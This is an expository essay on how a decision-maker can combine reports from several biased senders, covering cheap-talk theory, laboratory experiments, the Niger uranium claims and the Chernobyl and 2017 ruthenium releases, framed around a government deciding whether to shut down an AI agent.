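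*Mediated Cheap Talk Design (with proofs)* (2022) left open the problem of collusion among several senders. Arieli and colleagues have since shown that honest reporting withstands any coalition of fewer than half the senders. If larger coalitions can form, what the mediator can achieve depends on the senders' interests as well as the receiver's. They also warn that one party on the internet can easily pose as several, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. A government that counts reports would therefore need to know how many separate parties sent them.

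Sealed reporting can fail when observers discuss their reports beforehand, even if nothing binds them to what they agree. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (Vaccari, 2022) models senders who can do this. They can lie, but larger lies hurt them more, and the receiver has only two actions. Vaccari looks for procedures in which everyone reports honestly and the receiver always makes the right choice. Sealed reports can achieve this in some cases, but never in a way that survives such discussions. Among the simple procedures he compares, the only one that does is to hear two senders with opposed interests publicly and in turn.

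Suppose the government should shut the agent down if the severity is 0.5 or more. The service always wants a shutdown. Avoiding a shutdown adds 0.2 to the developer's payoff, and lying subtracts the size of the lie. The service speaks first. If it calls for a shutdown, the developer can prevent one only by reporting a severity of 0.3 or less.

When the severity is above 0.5, the developer would lose more than 0.2 by making such a report, so it doesn't lie. When the severity is 0.4, the developer can bear the loss from reporting 0.3 and defeat an unjustified call for a shutdown. The service knows this and would also lose by lying, so it reports honestly. The two also have no reason to collude, since their interests always conflict.

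In Vaccari's model, no procedure achieves his goal under cheap talk, where senders lose nothing by lying. The objection procedure for two opposed senders works even then, because the government there has a whole range of responses to choose from.

### What a second warning is worth

Several observers can also all be wrong without any of them lying if their reports rely on the same source, such as one set of logs.

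Suppose 5 per cent of suspected incidents are serious. Each honest observer detects 80 per cent of the serious ones and raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of the others. Out of 1,000 suspected incidents, 50 are serious. One observer detects 40 of these and raises false alarms in 95 of the other 950. Since 40 of its 135 warnings are correct, a single warning raises the chance that an incident is serious from 5 to about 30 per cent.

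A second observer whose errors are independent of the first's confirms 32 of the 40 correct warnings but, on average, only 9.5 of the 95 false ones. The chance that a confirmed warning is correct rises to about 77 per cent (32/41.5). If the second observer instead relies on the first one's logs, it confirms all 135 warnings, including every false one, and the chance stays at 30 per cent.

Silence from an independent observer is informative too. The second observer would miss 8 of the 40 serious incidents and stay silent on 85.5 of the 95 harmless ones. After one warning and one silence, the chance that the incident is serious is 8/93.5, or about 9 per cent.

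| What the government hears | Chance that the incident is serious |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5% |
| One warning | 30% |
| Two independent warnings | 77% |
| Three independent warnings | 96% |
| Two warnings from one shared source | 30% |
| Two warnings with a 10% chance of a shared source | 65% |
| Two warnings with a 50% chance of a shared source | 41% |
| One warning, while an independent observer stays silent | 9% |

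Even a small chance that one observer is repeating another can make joint false alarms much more likely. If two independent observers each raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of harmless cases, both do so in only 1 per cent. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the second is repeating the first, that figure nearly doubles to 1.9 per cent, while the chance that both detect a serious incident hardly changes.

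Dishonesty weakens a second warning in much the same way. Suppose two independent observers each want a stronger response and warn in a fifth of the cases where they see nothing alarming. Two warnings then raise the chance to only about 32 per cent, little higher than it would be after one honest warning.

The government can make this calculation only if it knows where the reports came from. Agreement alone doesn't show whether two observers each saw the hazard or relied on the same source. Disagreement helps a little, because it shows that neither observer was simply repeating the other.

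### The Niger uranium claims

In his January 2003 State of the Union address, President George W. Bush cited a British finding that Iraq had recently sought significant quantities of uranium from Africa. The wider claim drew on a series of reports about Niger, several of which turned out to have the same origin. This is called circular reporting, in which a single claim reaches an analyst by several routes and so seems to have been independently confirmed.

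According to the US Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's 2004 report on prewar intelligence about Iraq, the CIA circulated three reports, in October 2001, February 2002 and March 2002, about an alleged agreement by Niger to sell uranium to Iraq. All three came from the same foreign intelligence service. In October 2002, an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome copies of documents that appeared to record the deal. The following month, a French official told the State Department that France also had information about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger.

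By then, an analyst could cite three intelligence reports, a set of documents and a claim by a second foreign government. Britain had also said, in a dossier published in September 2002, that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa.

The United States passed the documents to the International Atomic Energy Agency in February 2003. On 7 March, the agency's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that they were not authentic. According to the Senate committee, the US government had learned three days earlier that the French assessment was based on the same documents. In 2005, a presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, reported that the CIA had come to believe the original foreign reporting was also based on the forgeries.

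Lord Butler's official review of British intelligence concluded in 2004 that the British claim was well founded. It found that Britain had intelligence from several sources about a visit by Iraqi officials to Niger in 1999, and did not have the forged documents when it made its assessment. Britain did not publish that intelligence, so outsiders could not judge how independent it was. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for Iraq's weapons programmes after the invasion, found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991.

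The reports looked independent because each service passed on its conclusion under its own name without revealing its source. Only the forger of the documents had to lie. With the detection rates used above, four independent warnings would raise a 5 per cent chance to more than 99 per cent. Four versions of one honest warning would raise it only to 30 per cent, and four versions of a forgery should leave it at 5 per cent.

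Park and Squintani (2024) study a related choice, in which a leader who already has some information chooses between two advisers. One shares most of the leader's aims but may have information that overlaps with the leader's. The other is more biased but has independent or more precise information. Neither is always the better choice, and a leader who consults both may even drop the more aligned adviser when the other becomes more biased.

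### Observers who choose what to learn

A shared source adds no new information, but it makes lies easier to detect. If two observers have read the same logs, any difference between their accounts proves that one of them has misreported, whereas observers who watched different networks may differ by accident. The government therefore can't get the full benefit of both cross-checking and independent observation.

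Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou (2021), in *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk*, study observers who decide how far their information overlaps. Two experts with identical interests each choose an investigation, see its result privately and send a report. The decision-maker knows which investigations they chose but can't check the results, so their reports are cheap talk. In one equilibrium, both experts choose the same investigation and report the result honestly.

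If the reports don't match, the decision-maker knows somebody lied but not who. It then takes an action that the experts like no better than the one it would have taken after honest reports, whatever the investigation found. Atakan and colleagues prove that such an action always exists for the investigation the experts like best. Having more than one expert also benefits the experts, because a lone expert would be tempted to misreport and the decision-maker would not believe it.

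The experts may still choose to learn very little that helps the decision-maker. In one example, adapted here to an incident, the incident initially has a 45 per cent chance of being serious. The government prefers a mild response if the chance is below 30 per cent, a moderate one between 30 and 60, and a drastic one above 60. The experts prefer either extreme to the moderate response, so they choose a test that moves the chance to exactly 30 or exactly 60 per cent. The government is then just willing to switch to the response they want, but it does no better than it would have done without the test.

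A more informative test, which moves the chance to 20 or 80 per cent, would help the government. The experts would report its result honestly in another equilibrium, but the government can't count on reaching that equilibrium. Matching reports show that the experts described the result truthfully, but not that they looked for the right thing. The same doubt arises when one evaluator tests AI systems for several firms, because every report then depends on that evaluator's choice of tests.

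This problem does not arise in the model with squared losses and biases in the same direction. Both observers would choose to learn the exact severity because, before the incident, they too would expect to benefit from a response that fits it.

### Letting observers talk in small groups

Wolinsky, in *Eliciting Information From Multiple Experts*, finds that a decision-maker, such as a government, can learn nothing useful from like-minded observers if it keeps them apart. This happens when the experts share interests that differ sharply from the decision-maker's, they can't communicate with one another, and the decision-maker can't commit to a rule. According to Valsecchi, Wolinsky's decision-maker extracts more than the experts would like to reveal by dividing them into groups, letting them talk only within their group, and taking one report from each group.

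The model isn't pure cheap talk. Each expert makes one of two possible observations, and one of the two can be proved.

An example shows how grouping can help. Six engineers at the developer's firm each have an independent 20 per cent chance of finding a warning sign. An engineer who finds one can prove it or hide it, but an engineer who finds nothing cannot prove it. The benefit of a shutdown rises steadily with the number of signs. The government breaks even on a shutdown at 1.5 signs, so it wants one if there are two or more. The engineers break even at 2.4, so they want a shutdown only if there are at least three.

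If the engineers report separately and the others disclose everything, one engineer's sign changes the decision only when exactly one colleague has also found a sign. In that case there are only two signs, too few for the engineer to want a shutdown, so the engineer hides the sign. If all six confer, they reveal their evidence only when they have at least three signs.

Now suppose they are divided into two groups of three, and one group has found two signs. Its evidence matters only if the other group stays silent, which in this equilibrium means finding at most one sign. A silent group has found 0.43 signs on average, which brings the expected total to 2.43. That is just above the engineers' break-even point, so the first group discloses.

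The government still gets a shutdown whenever there are three or more signs, since one group must then hold at least two. It also gets a shutdown in two-fifths of the cases with exactly two signs, which all six engineers together would have hidden. The government gains because neither group knows what the other has found.

In this example, the engineers can prove only what they would rather hide. Cabau and Li (2022), in *Verifiability and effective persuasion*, extend Wolinsky's model and find that full revelation is possible when the provable observations support the experts' common bias. If six security vendors wanted more shutdowns than the government did, each would willingly prove any warning sign it had found and couldn't invent one, so the government could count the signs they proved.

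### When observers can prove what they saw

Proof also changes what the government gains from adding a source with the opposite bias. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) compares one biased source with two that have opposite biases. In its main model, as in Vaccari's earlier one, larger lies are more costly. The paper also covers the extreme cases, in which lies are free or impossible.

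Suppose the observers can lie without penalty, every severity is equally likely, and the government wants to shut the agent down when the severity is above 0.5. The service wants a shutdown above 0.3 and the developer only above 0.6. If each recommends what it prefers, they disagree when the severity is between 0.3 and 0.6. The average severity in that range is 0.45, so the government leaves the agent running, which is a mistake only when the severity is between 0.5 and 0.6. If the government heard from the service alone, it would order an unnecessary shutdown whenever the severity was between 0.3 and 0.5.

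If the developer instead wanted a shutdown only above 0.8, the average severity in the disputed range would be 0.55. The government would then always follow the service, whatever the developer advised. Sanesi and Vaccari find that under cheap talk, making the second source more biased never helps the receiver in the equilibria they compare.

The second source has a much stronger effect when evidence is checkable. Suppose either side can prove the exact severity or withhold it. The service can prove that a shutdown is justified whenever it is, and the developer can prove that it isn't in all other cases. In every equilibrium, the government makes the right decision, except in the borderline case where it is indifferent.

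The main model lies between these extremes. It has many equilibria, so Sanesi and Vaccari use the same criterion to select among them with one source and with two. Under that criterion, adding the opposed source improves the receiver's decisions if lying is costly enough for that source. They also prove that three or more sources can all report honestly in equilibrium if the receiver believes the figure on which all but one agree. They don't claim that this equilibrium survives coordinated lies.

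Gieczewski and Titova (2026), in *Coalition-Proof Disclosure*, use "coalition" in a different sense. Their model has a single sender, and a coalition is a group of situations in which the sender would want to send the same message. Most of their results concern checkable evidence, with cheap talk as a special case. They reject an equilibrium if the sender could name some situations and announce a different way of reporting that would benefit it in exactly those situations, even when the receiver understands the announcement correctly.

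In one of Gieczewski and Titova's examples, an officeholder knows whether a left-wing or a right-wing challenger would suit a voter better, and can prove it or stay silent. The voter gets a payoff of 1 from the better challenger, 0 from the other and 0.9 from keeping the officeholder. A voter who learns nothing from silence keeps the officeholder. The officeholder would reveal the truth only if the voter treated silence as strong evidence for one particular challenger, even though the officeholder has the same reason to stay silent whichever challenger is better. Gieczewski and Titova reject that inference, which leaves only the equilibrium in which the officeholder stays silent.

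A government faces the same difficulty if a developer withholds logs that would show which of two safeguards failed, and revealing either failure would hurt the developer equally. The government has no good reason to infer from the developer's silence that one safeguard failed rather than the other. But if the logs would show only how severe the incident was, the government can take silence as a sign of the worst possible incident.

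## How people report and compare reports in experiments

To test these theories, experimenters pay students to play the senders and the receiver. A computer draws the state of the world at random and shows it only to the senders, who then report to the receiver. Each player earns more the closer the receiver's response comes to that player's target. The experimenters know the true state, so they can see who lied and by how much, which outsiders can rarely do after a real incident.

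### Whether a second sender helps

Battaglini, Lai and colleagues (2017), in *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees*, tested a situation much like that of the developer and the intelligence service. The state was a number from 0 to 100, and two senders with opposed biases of equal size simultaneously reported a number on the same scale. Converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the biases were 0.1 in some sessions and 0.2 in others. The main sessions involved 320 undergraduates in Hong Kong, who each kept one role for 30 rounds. Another 233 students played variants.

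Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium predicts full revelation at both sizes of bias, so the response should rise by 1 when the severity rises by 1. In Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium, the receiver falls back on the midpoint when the reports don't match, which implies a rise of 0.94 with the smaller bias and 0.49 with the larger. The students' responses rose by 0.85 and 0.60. At a severity of 0.80, the average response was therefore about 0.75 with the smaller bias and 0.66 with the larger, so receivers still learned from the reports, but less when the senders were more biased.

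Both theories predict that two opposed senders are better than one. In the experiment, Battaglini and colleagues found no statistically significant benefit from the second sender at either size of bias. This is partly because students who were the only sender revealed more than the theory predicts, which left less for a second sender to add.

Reporting in turn did not help either. In *The limited value of a second opinion*, Minozzi and Woon (2019) varied the number of senders, the size of their biases, and whether the biases were alike or opposed. Receivers did no better with a second opinion in any condition. Krishna and Morgan predict roughly this result when the biases are alike, but they predict that a second sender helps when the biases are opposed. Here too, receivers learned more from a single sender than the theory allows.

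A second sender helped when there were two questions to answer. Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, ran eight versions of a game with 492 students in Taiwan. The state was either left or right and either up or down, and the senders simultaneously recommended one of the four matching actions. Each wanted a different action from the receiver, but the first had reason to be honest about left or right if the second was honest about up or down, and vice versa. The theory therefore predicts that the receiver always finds the true state.

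Over the last 30 of 50 rounds, receivers succeeded 48 per cent of the time with two senders and 39 per cent with one. Guessing would have given 25 per cent. The second sender helped more in a version where each sender wanted the receiver to get its own question right whatever the other sender said. In that version, receivers succeeded 73 per cent of the time with two senders and 45 per cent with one.

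*Communication with multiple senders* (Vespa and Wilson, 2016) describes an experiment with 249 students in New York in which the state was much harder to find. The state was a position on each of two circles, measured in degrees, so there were 129,600 possibilities. Because a circle has no ends, no pair of reports could point off the scale. The senders simultaneously reported a position on each circle, and their biases were at right angles and about 60 degrees each. In each version of the game, the theory predicts full revelation by the method of adding and subtracting reports.

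In the simplest version, each sender was unbiased on one circle, so the receiver only had to follow the unbiased sender on each. On a measure that runs from 0 per cent for no information to 100 per cent for full revelation, the receivers reached 77 per cent. Almost a quarter of their responses were exactly right. In another version, both senders wanted to move the response the same way on one circle and in opposite ways on the other, like the security vendor and the rival's intelligence service when they reported on severity and foreign responsibility. The receivers in that version reached only 39 per cent.

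### What senders do wrong

Most senders exaggerated in the direction of their bias. In the simplest version of the circle game, senders with a bias of 60 degrees on one circle overstated the position on that circle by about 50 degrees on average, and hardly misstated the position on the other.

This kind of exaggeration, like that in the vendor's reports in the earlier example, does no harm by itself, but the method works only if the vendor exaggerates both figures by the same amount. In the simplest version of the experiment, 82 per cent of reports were within 10 degrees of the direction the theory requires, but only 49 per cent were in the version that resembles the vendor and the service. Vespa and Wilson estimate that stray reports account for at most about half of the information lost.

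Senders also exaggerated more when the receiver was likely to average their reports. When the biases were 45 degrees on each circle, senders overstated by about 62 degrees on the circle where they disagreed and by about 53 degrees on the one where they agreed. They went past their own targets, as a sender should if it expects the receiver to take an average.

In the left-or-right game, senders lied mostly in states where their interest in honesty depended on the other sender. In one such state, the first sender told the whole truth 26 per cent of the time and recommended its own favourite action 47 per cent of the time. The receivers didn't punish this lie. Given how the other players behaved, the sender earned an average of 21.2 points from recommending its favourite and 21.3 from honesty.

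In the opposite failure, senders tell more truth than the theory predicts. This helps the receiver, but competition may reduce it. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, Minozzi and Woon (2016) had two senders report simultaneously on a single scale to a receiver who didn't know their biases. At first the reports conveyed more than the equilibrium predicts, but the senders exaggerated more as the game went on, and communication broke down. Models of limited reasoning or gradual learning explained only part of the change. In related work, they concluded that competition crowds out people's reluctance to lie.

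Similarly, *Trust me* (2022) reports that in an experiment, sellers of low-quality products lied more when they competed with each other, even those who strongly disliked lying, and that both buyers and sellers ended up worse off. The sellers were describing their own products, so buyers could not compare two accounts of the same thing. The result still suggests that a second sender can make the first less honest as well as easier to check, a drawback that the cheap-talk models leave out.

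### What receivers do wrong

When the two senders' biases were opposed, most receivers in the circle game averaged the reports, giving more weight to the less biased sender. With biases of −30 and 50 degrees, for example, many gave the first sender's report a weight of about five-eighths. A minority weighted both reports equally even though they knew one sender was more biased, which Vespa and Wilson call "false equivalence".

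When both senders wanted to move the response the same way, receivers most commonly started from the less exaggerated report and subtracted a fixed amount, often about the size of the smaller bias. This is close to the lower-report rule with a correction for exaggeration, and it is sensible for a single question. A large minority of receivers averaged the two reports here too, which makes little sense when both are probably too high.

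Almost no receivers used the answers to one question to interpret the answers to the other. Suppose the severity of the incident is 0.6 and the rival country's responsibility is 0.2. The vendor exaggerates both figures by 0.2, twice its bias of 0.1, and reports a severity of 0.8 and a responsibility of 0.4. The service reports its own target, a severity of 0.7 and a responsibility of 0.1. A government that reasoned like these receivers would subtract 0.1 from the lower severity, 0.7, and get the correct 0.6. It would then average the two responsibility figures and get 0.25, which is too high.

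Both senders want to overstate severity by the same amount, so the government can infer from the vendor's higher severity figure that the vendor exaggerated more. It should therefore trust the vendor's responsibility figure less. By ignoring this, the government also rewards the vendor for exaggerating. If the vendor had exaggerated by three times its bias, the average would have been 0.30, the value it wanted.

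| Biases of the two senders on the two circles, in degrees | What receivers achieved | Best rule that treats the circles separately | Rule that combines them |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 60) and (60, 0) | 77% | the two rules coincide | the two rules coincide |
| (−30, 50) and (50, 30) | 56% | 75% | 81% |
| (−45, 45) and (45, 45) | 39% | 59% | 72% |

The two right-hand columns apply each rule to the reports that the students actually sent. Vespa and Wilson mainly blame the failure to combine the circles, but that explains only 13 of the 33 percentage points that receivers lost in the last row. They lost the other 20 because they didn't apply even the best separate rule consistently. The circles themselves probably caused some of this. Two positions on a circle have two midpoints, unlike two positions on a scale from 0 to 1, and receivers chose from the wrong side in 28 per cent of cases in this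 version.

On a single scale, averaging the reports of two opposed senders gives the correct answer if they exaggerate equally. It fails when one exaggerates more or reaches the end of the scale. Suppose the severity is 0.80 and both senders exaggerate by 0.40 in opposite directions. The developer reports 0.40, but the service can't report more than 1, so the midpoint is 0.70. This limit pulls responses to severe incidents down and responses to mild ones up, which may be one reason the students in Hong Kong responded too weakly to changes in severity.

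Battaglini and colleagues also describe a "confusion effect". A receiver with one report tends to follow it, but a receiver with two conflicting reports may "freeze" and ignore both. With the larger bias, 10.7 per cent of responses were within half a point of 50 on the 100-point scale, compared with only 0.5 per cent of the true states. A response near 50 doesn't prove that the receiver ignored the reports, because someone who averaged reports of 0 and 100 would also choose 50. In either case, the receiver hasn't distinguished a grave incident from a harmless one.

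Some fully revealing equilibria require strange responses from the receiver, and the experiment with students in Taiwan tested directly whether people respond that way. In one version of the game, the state could not be both right and down. If the first sender said "right" and the second said "down", the receiver therefore knew that someone had lied. To deter both lies, the receiver had to choose left and up, which contradicted both messages, at least 80 per cent of the time. Receivers made that choice only 21 per cent of the time. In most of the other cases, they believed one sender and ignored the other.

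The senders took advantage of this. Compared with a version in which all four states were possible, honest reporting in the states where lying was tempting fell from 89 to 40 per cent for the first sender and from 79 to 41 per cent for the second, though the second fall was not statistically significant. At the end, Lai and colleagues asked the receivers what state they would infer from such a pair of messages, and none named the one that the equilibrium requires. This is strong evidence against relying on the kind of deterrent responses that support full revelation on a single scale, because the game was simple and receivers still chose the natural interpretation after having 50 rounds to learn it.

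### Asking each sender for less

Receivers found the true state far more often when the rules limited what each sender could say. When the first sender could report only left or right and the second only up or down, receivers were correct 84 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent when both senders could recommend any action. They followed the combined messages in more than nine cases out of ten, which gave the senders a reason to be honest.

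The limit worked equally well when the first sender's question combined left-right with up-down. This sender could say only that the state was "left and up or right and down", or that it was one of the other two. The second sender's answer then identified which of the two remaining states it was. Receivers again succeeded 84 per cent of the time.

For the government, this would mean asking the vendor only for the difference between severity and responsibility, and the service only for their sum. The government would then have no conflicting statements to average. But a difference between two points on a continuous scale is harder to report than a choice between two pairs, and the students who faced a continuous problem could always state a full position. The government also couldn't check one report against the other, as when two observers split a figure between them.

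### Practice and feedback

Practice had mixed effects. In the Taiwanese game with two senders and unrestricted messages, receivers' success rate was 48 per cent over the last 30 rounds and 58 per cent over the last ten. In a version that differed only in its labels for the states and actions, the rate was 46 per cent over both periods.

Students in the circle game had played both senders' roles before the rounds that counted most towards these results, so they knew how exaggeration looked from the sender's side. They also saw the true state and everyone's choices after each of the first 15 rounds. Vespa and Wilson gave one group ten more rounds as receivers and showed other groups a flat map instead of two circles, but neither change made a substantial difference.

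More practice could lead senders to exaggerate more, as they did over the course of Minozzi and Woon's experiment. Receivers learn from feedback how much to discount a report, but senders also learn from it how much exaggeration receivers will tolerate. A government would benefit less from feedback than these students did, because serious incidents are rare and the parties may still dispute how severe one was years later.

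### From students to governments and firms

The players earned little, averaging about $16 in Hong Kong and $28 in Taiwan, while payments in New York could range from $10 to $40. But the amounts depended heavily on performance, at least in New York, where a receiver could expect $20 for a round with full revelation and less than $6 for one with no information.

The best reason to expect governments to do better than the students is that they can prepare the missed calculation in advance. It is a few lines of arithmetic that an analyst could write and colleagues could check, leaving the duty officer only to enter the figures. The students' failure to combine two questions may therefore be better evidence about unaided judgement than about what an organisation can do.

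But in the circle game, the students knew the size and direction of each sender's bias, and that both senders had seen the state exactly. No duty officer has that information. An analyst who had to guess the biases could apply the right formula and still get the wrong answer. Experience and resources don't guarantee good comparisons either. In the Niger uranium case, professional intelligence services with months to work mistook several versions of one claim for separate confirmation.

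It would be unwise to count on firms and governments for the extra honesty that single senders showed in the laboratory. A student in an experiment who dislikes lying gives up a few dollars by being honest, while a developer that fears a shutdown order might lose its main product. Firms and governments also choose their words through lawyers and press officers, who can mislead without feeling personally responsible.

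A firm can suffer for a false report in ways that a student in an experiment can't. It may be prosecuted, its employees may contradict it, and it will have to deal with the same officials again. A report that carries these penalties is no longer pure cheap talk. The penalties can make reports more reliable, but they depend on someone eventually finding out the truth.

Vespa and Wilson note that the London Interbank Offered Rate, a benchmark for interest on many contracts, came from a regular survey of banks about their borrowing costs. The published figure was a trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest, and so resembles acting on the middle figure. Investigators alleged that bankers had colluded on what to report. Professionals with large sums at stake may therefore look for weaknesses in a reporting rule more actively than students in a laboratory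 do.

The differences between versions of a game are more likely to carry over outside the laboratory than the success rates. Officials would probably be even more reluctant than students to choose a response that contradicts both sources, because they would have to defend it in public. The finding that a second sender adds nothing on a single scale is less secure, because it arose partly from students being unusually informative when they reported alone. If a developer reporting alone is less honest than those students were, a government would gain more from hearing a second sender.

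## Radioactive releases measured by several states

Radioactive clouds cross borders, and any country with a suitable air filter can measure them. In April 1986 and in autumn 2017, several countries detected a release that the country of origin had not announced. These reports were partly verifiable, because a laboratory can keep its filters for others to measure again, and a neighbour sampling the same air could expose an invented figure. But most of the instruments were far from the source, and some of what governments wanted to know could only be learned there.

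### Chernobyl, April 1986

A reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded early on Saturday, 26 April 1986. The Soviet government told no other country. On Monday morning, monitors at Forsmark, a nuclear plant on the Swedish coast north of Stockholm, detected radioactivity on workers' shoes. Kyiv Post, which interviewed a Swedish meteorologist, puts the first alarm just before 7 a.m., while a chronology from the Dutch nuclear archive Laka lists an alarm at 9 a.m.

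The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) gives times for most of the events that followed. The time of the Soviet announcement comes from *Time* magazine and has been converted from Moscow time.

| Swedish time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 April | Radiation begins to rise at some Swedish monitoring stations |
| 28 April, about 10:00 | The institute learns of the readings at Forsmark |
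| 10:30 | Its emergency task force meets, and soon hears of abnormal readings at Studsvik, about 200 km down the coast |
| 12:15 | The National Defence Research Institute learns of a presumed release at Forsmark and analyses an air filter from Stockholm |
| About 13:00 | It reports that a reactor accident has occurred and that the air came from the Soviet Union |
| 19:00 | Soviet television announces an accident at Chernobyl |

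The Swedes first suspected Forsmark, according to SGU's *Airborne gamma radiation measurements after the Chernobyl accident*, and the plant evacuated all nonessential personnel. But radiation inside the reactor buildings was normal, and a leak at Forsmark could not easily explain the readings at Studsvik. Laboratories in Finland and Denmark then confirmed that they had also detected airborne radioactivity.

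The defence institute ran a network of sensitive air samplers built to detect nuclear tests. It could tell a reactor accident from a bomb by comparing the amounts of different radioactive substances on a filter. Caesium-134, for example, builds up in reactor fuel over months, but a bomb produces very little of it. A filter that ran near Stockholm from that afternoon held about half as much caesium-134 as caesium-137. The institute also received a daily calculation of where the air over Stockholm had come from. The air over the city that morning had crossed Ukraine, Belarus and the Baltic republics, which ruled out the Swedish reactors and left five candidate sites in the Soviet Union, including Chernobyl.

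When the Nordic governments asked Moscow for an explanation, Soviet nuclear officials said they knew of no incident, according to RFE/RL. Time reports that the denials lasted six hours. The four-sentence announcement that ended them named the plant and admitted damage to a reactor, but did not mention when the accident had happened, how much radioactivity had escaped or whether anyone had died.

### Reading the Soviet admission

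Sweden, Denmark and Finland all reported contamination, although they had different interests. Sweden had 12 reactors, and its nuclear industry would have preferred a foreign source to a leak at Forsmark. Denmark had decided against nuclear power the year before, so it had less reason to protect the industry. Finland ran Soviet-designed reactors and tried to stay on good terms with Moscow, which gave it a reason to play the readings down. Each country had its own instruments, so a fault at one laboratory could not explain why all three found contamination.

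The Soviet government wanted a weak response. In the cheap-talk models, a sender who wants a weak response is more informative when it admits a serious incident than when it denies one. Western diplomats in Moscow reasoned similarly. UPI (1986) reported that the Soviet Union had never before acknowledged a nuclear accident, so the diplomats took this one to be major. One said the Soviet statement "almost certainly indicated that the death toll was high".

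The diplomats were right that the accident was very serious but wrong about the death toll, which was then two workers. Another 28 people died of acute radiation sickness over the following months. The Soviet government's four-sentence admission was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because it came only after neighbouring countries had detected the cloud. Any release large enough to set off alarms in Sweden might have forced the same admission.

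Sweden could protect itself without knowing how many people had died in Ukraine, because it could measure the contamination on its own soil. It kept cows indoors until grass samples showed that grazing was safe. But its instruments could not show how much more radioactivity would arrive. The reactor kept releasing it for about ten days, and a second, weaker cloud reached Sweden around 9 May.

In August 1986, Soviet scientists gave a detailed account of the Chernobyl accident at a meeting of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. Later assessments roughly doubled their estimate of the caesium released, because the Soviet figure had counted only what fell inside the Soviet Union. Foreign measurements could correct that figure, but not the account of the cause. The Soviet scientists mostly blamed the plant's operators, and the IAEA's safety advisers largely accepted this until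 1992. After receiving new information from Soviet experts, the advisers then gave more weight to flaws in the reactor's design.

### Honest readings that seem to conflict

Even within Sweden, measurements varied widely. Outdoor radiation rose about a hundredfold near the town of Gävle, where it rained as the cloud passed, while some monitoring stations detected no increase. The radiation institute also found that organisations had published different quantities in different units, so figures that agreed could look contradictory. The institute had released its data openly, but this did not always make people trust it more.

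Agreement between stations could also be misleading. The institute warns that its sampling method understated the iodine-131 in the air by a factor of about five. Other stations using the same method would have made the same error, so comparing their results would not have revealed it.

### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

On 2 October 2017, an Italian laboratory reported ruthenium-106 in the air over Milan. This radioactive metal forms in nuclear fuel and does not occur naturally. The laboratory alerted the Ring of Five, an informal network through which scientists in 22 countries exchange measurements. Czech, Austrian and Norwegian laboratories reported the same substance that day, before their governments had commented publicly.

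*Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium from an undeclared major nuclear release* (Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues, 2019) collected the measurements and estimated a release of 250 terabecquerels, or 250 trillion radioactive decays per second. World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release* reports 176 measuring stations in 29 countries, while the 2019 paper refers to about 330 sampling locations for air and fallout together.

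The ruthenium-106 cloud was harmless in Europe. The German Environment Ministry's *Source of the ruthenium-106 detected in Europe probably located in Southern Urals* (8 October 2017) put the highest German reading at 5 millibecquerels per cubic metre. Breathing that air for a week would give a smaller dose than an hour of natural background radiation.

The highest reading, 176 millibecquerels, came from Romania, which at first made Romania look like a possible source. But Romanian stations ran each filter for about ten hours, while many others in Europe changed theirs weekly. If a cloud with a concentration of 70 passes a station in one day, a daily filter records 70 and a weekly one records 10. When Masson and colleagues adjusted all the readings to a seven-day period, Romania no longer stood out.

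They then tested the possible explanations.

| Possible source | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| An accident at a nuclear reactor | The filters held none of the many other substances that a reactor would have released |
| A melted medical source | A typical source for treating eye tumours holds less than 10 million becquerels, so 250 terabecquerels would need at least 25 million of them |
| A satellite burning up | Concentrations were lower on mountains than in the valleys, and space agencies reported no missing satellite |
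| A site in Romania | The cloud arrived from the east and was already wide enough to reach many Romanian stations at once |

This left the reprocessing of used nuclear fuel as the possible source. Some filters also held traces of ruthenium-103, which decays much faster, so the ratio of ruthenium-103 to ruthenium-106 halves about every 44 days. From the measured ratio of about 0.00027, Masson and colleagues calculated that the fuel had left its reactor only 530 to 590 days earlier. Western plants usually wait at least four years before reprocessing fuel, so this short interval helped narrow the search further.

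Weather calculations traced the air back to the southern Urals in Russia, where the Mayak complex reprocesses fuel. Masson and colleagues call Mayak a "likely candidate". They suggest the accident happened while Mayak was preparing a powerful cerium source for a physics experiment in Italy. Such a source would have required unusually fresh fuel, and Mayak cancelled the order soon after the release. This explanation fits the evidence, but no measurement confirms it.

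*Source reconstruction via deposition measurements of an undeclared radiological atmospheric release* (Van Leuven, De Meutter and colleagues, 2025) lists seven earlier studies of the release. Five place it at Mayak, one gives a small area that includes Mayak, and one gives no location. Estimates of its size range from 130 to 1,100 terabecquerels. All seven studies relied on measurements of the same cloud in the air, and many probably used the same readings, so they are not seven independent confirmations. Van Leuven and colleagues provide a partly separate check, using only 30 fallout measurements, all taken more than 1,000 km from Mayak. They found that fallout measurements could also locate the source.

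### Russia's account

On 9 October 2017, authorities in two Urals regions ruled out a release there. Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, attributed the ruthenium to natural background radiation, according to Russian press reports cited by Bellona, an environmental group. That explanation can't be right, because the substance does not occur naturally.

On 21 November, Russia's weather service, Roshydromet, announced that it had measured ruthenium-106 in the southern Urals in late September. It found 986 times the earlier level at one station near Mayak. The multiple is so large because the air normally contains almost no ruthenium-106, and the concentration there was lower than in parts of Romania. The announcement was still important because Roshydromet, as a Russian agency, had no obvious reason to support foreign suspicions. Rosatom repeated the next day that none of its facilities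 was the source.

In December, Russian officials said the soil around Mayak contained no trace of ruthenium and suggested that the source was a satellite. After the 2019 study appeared, Rosatom argued that a release of 250 terabecquerels would have set off alarms and forced an evacuation. It also said an independent laboratory had tested 250 Mayak employees and found no excess exposure.

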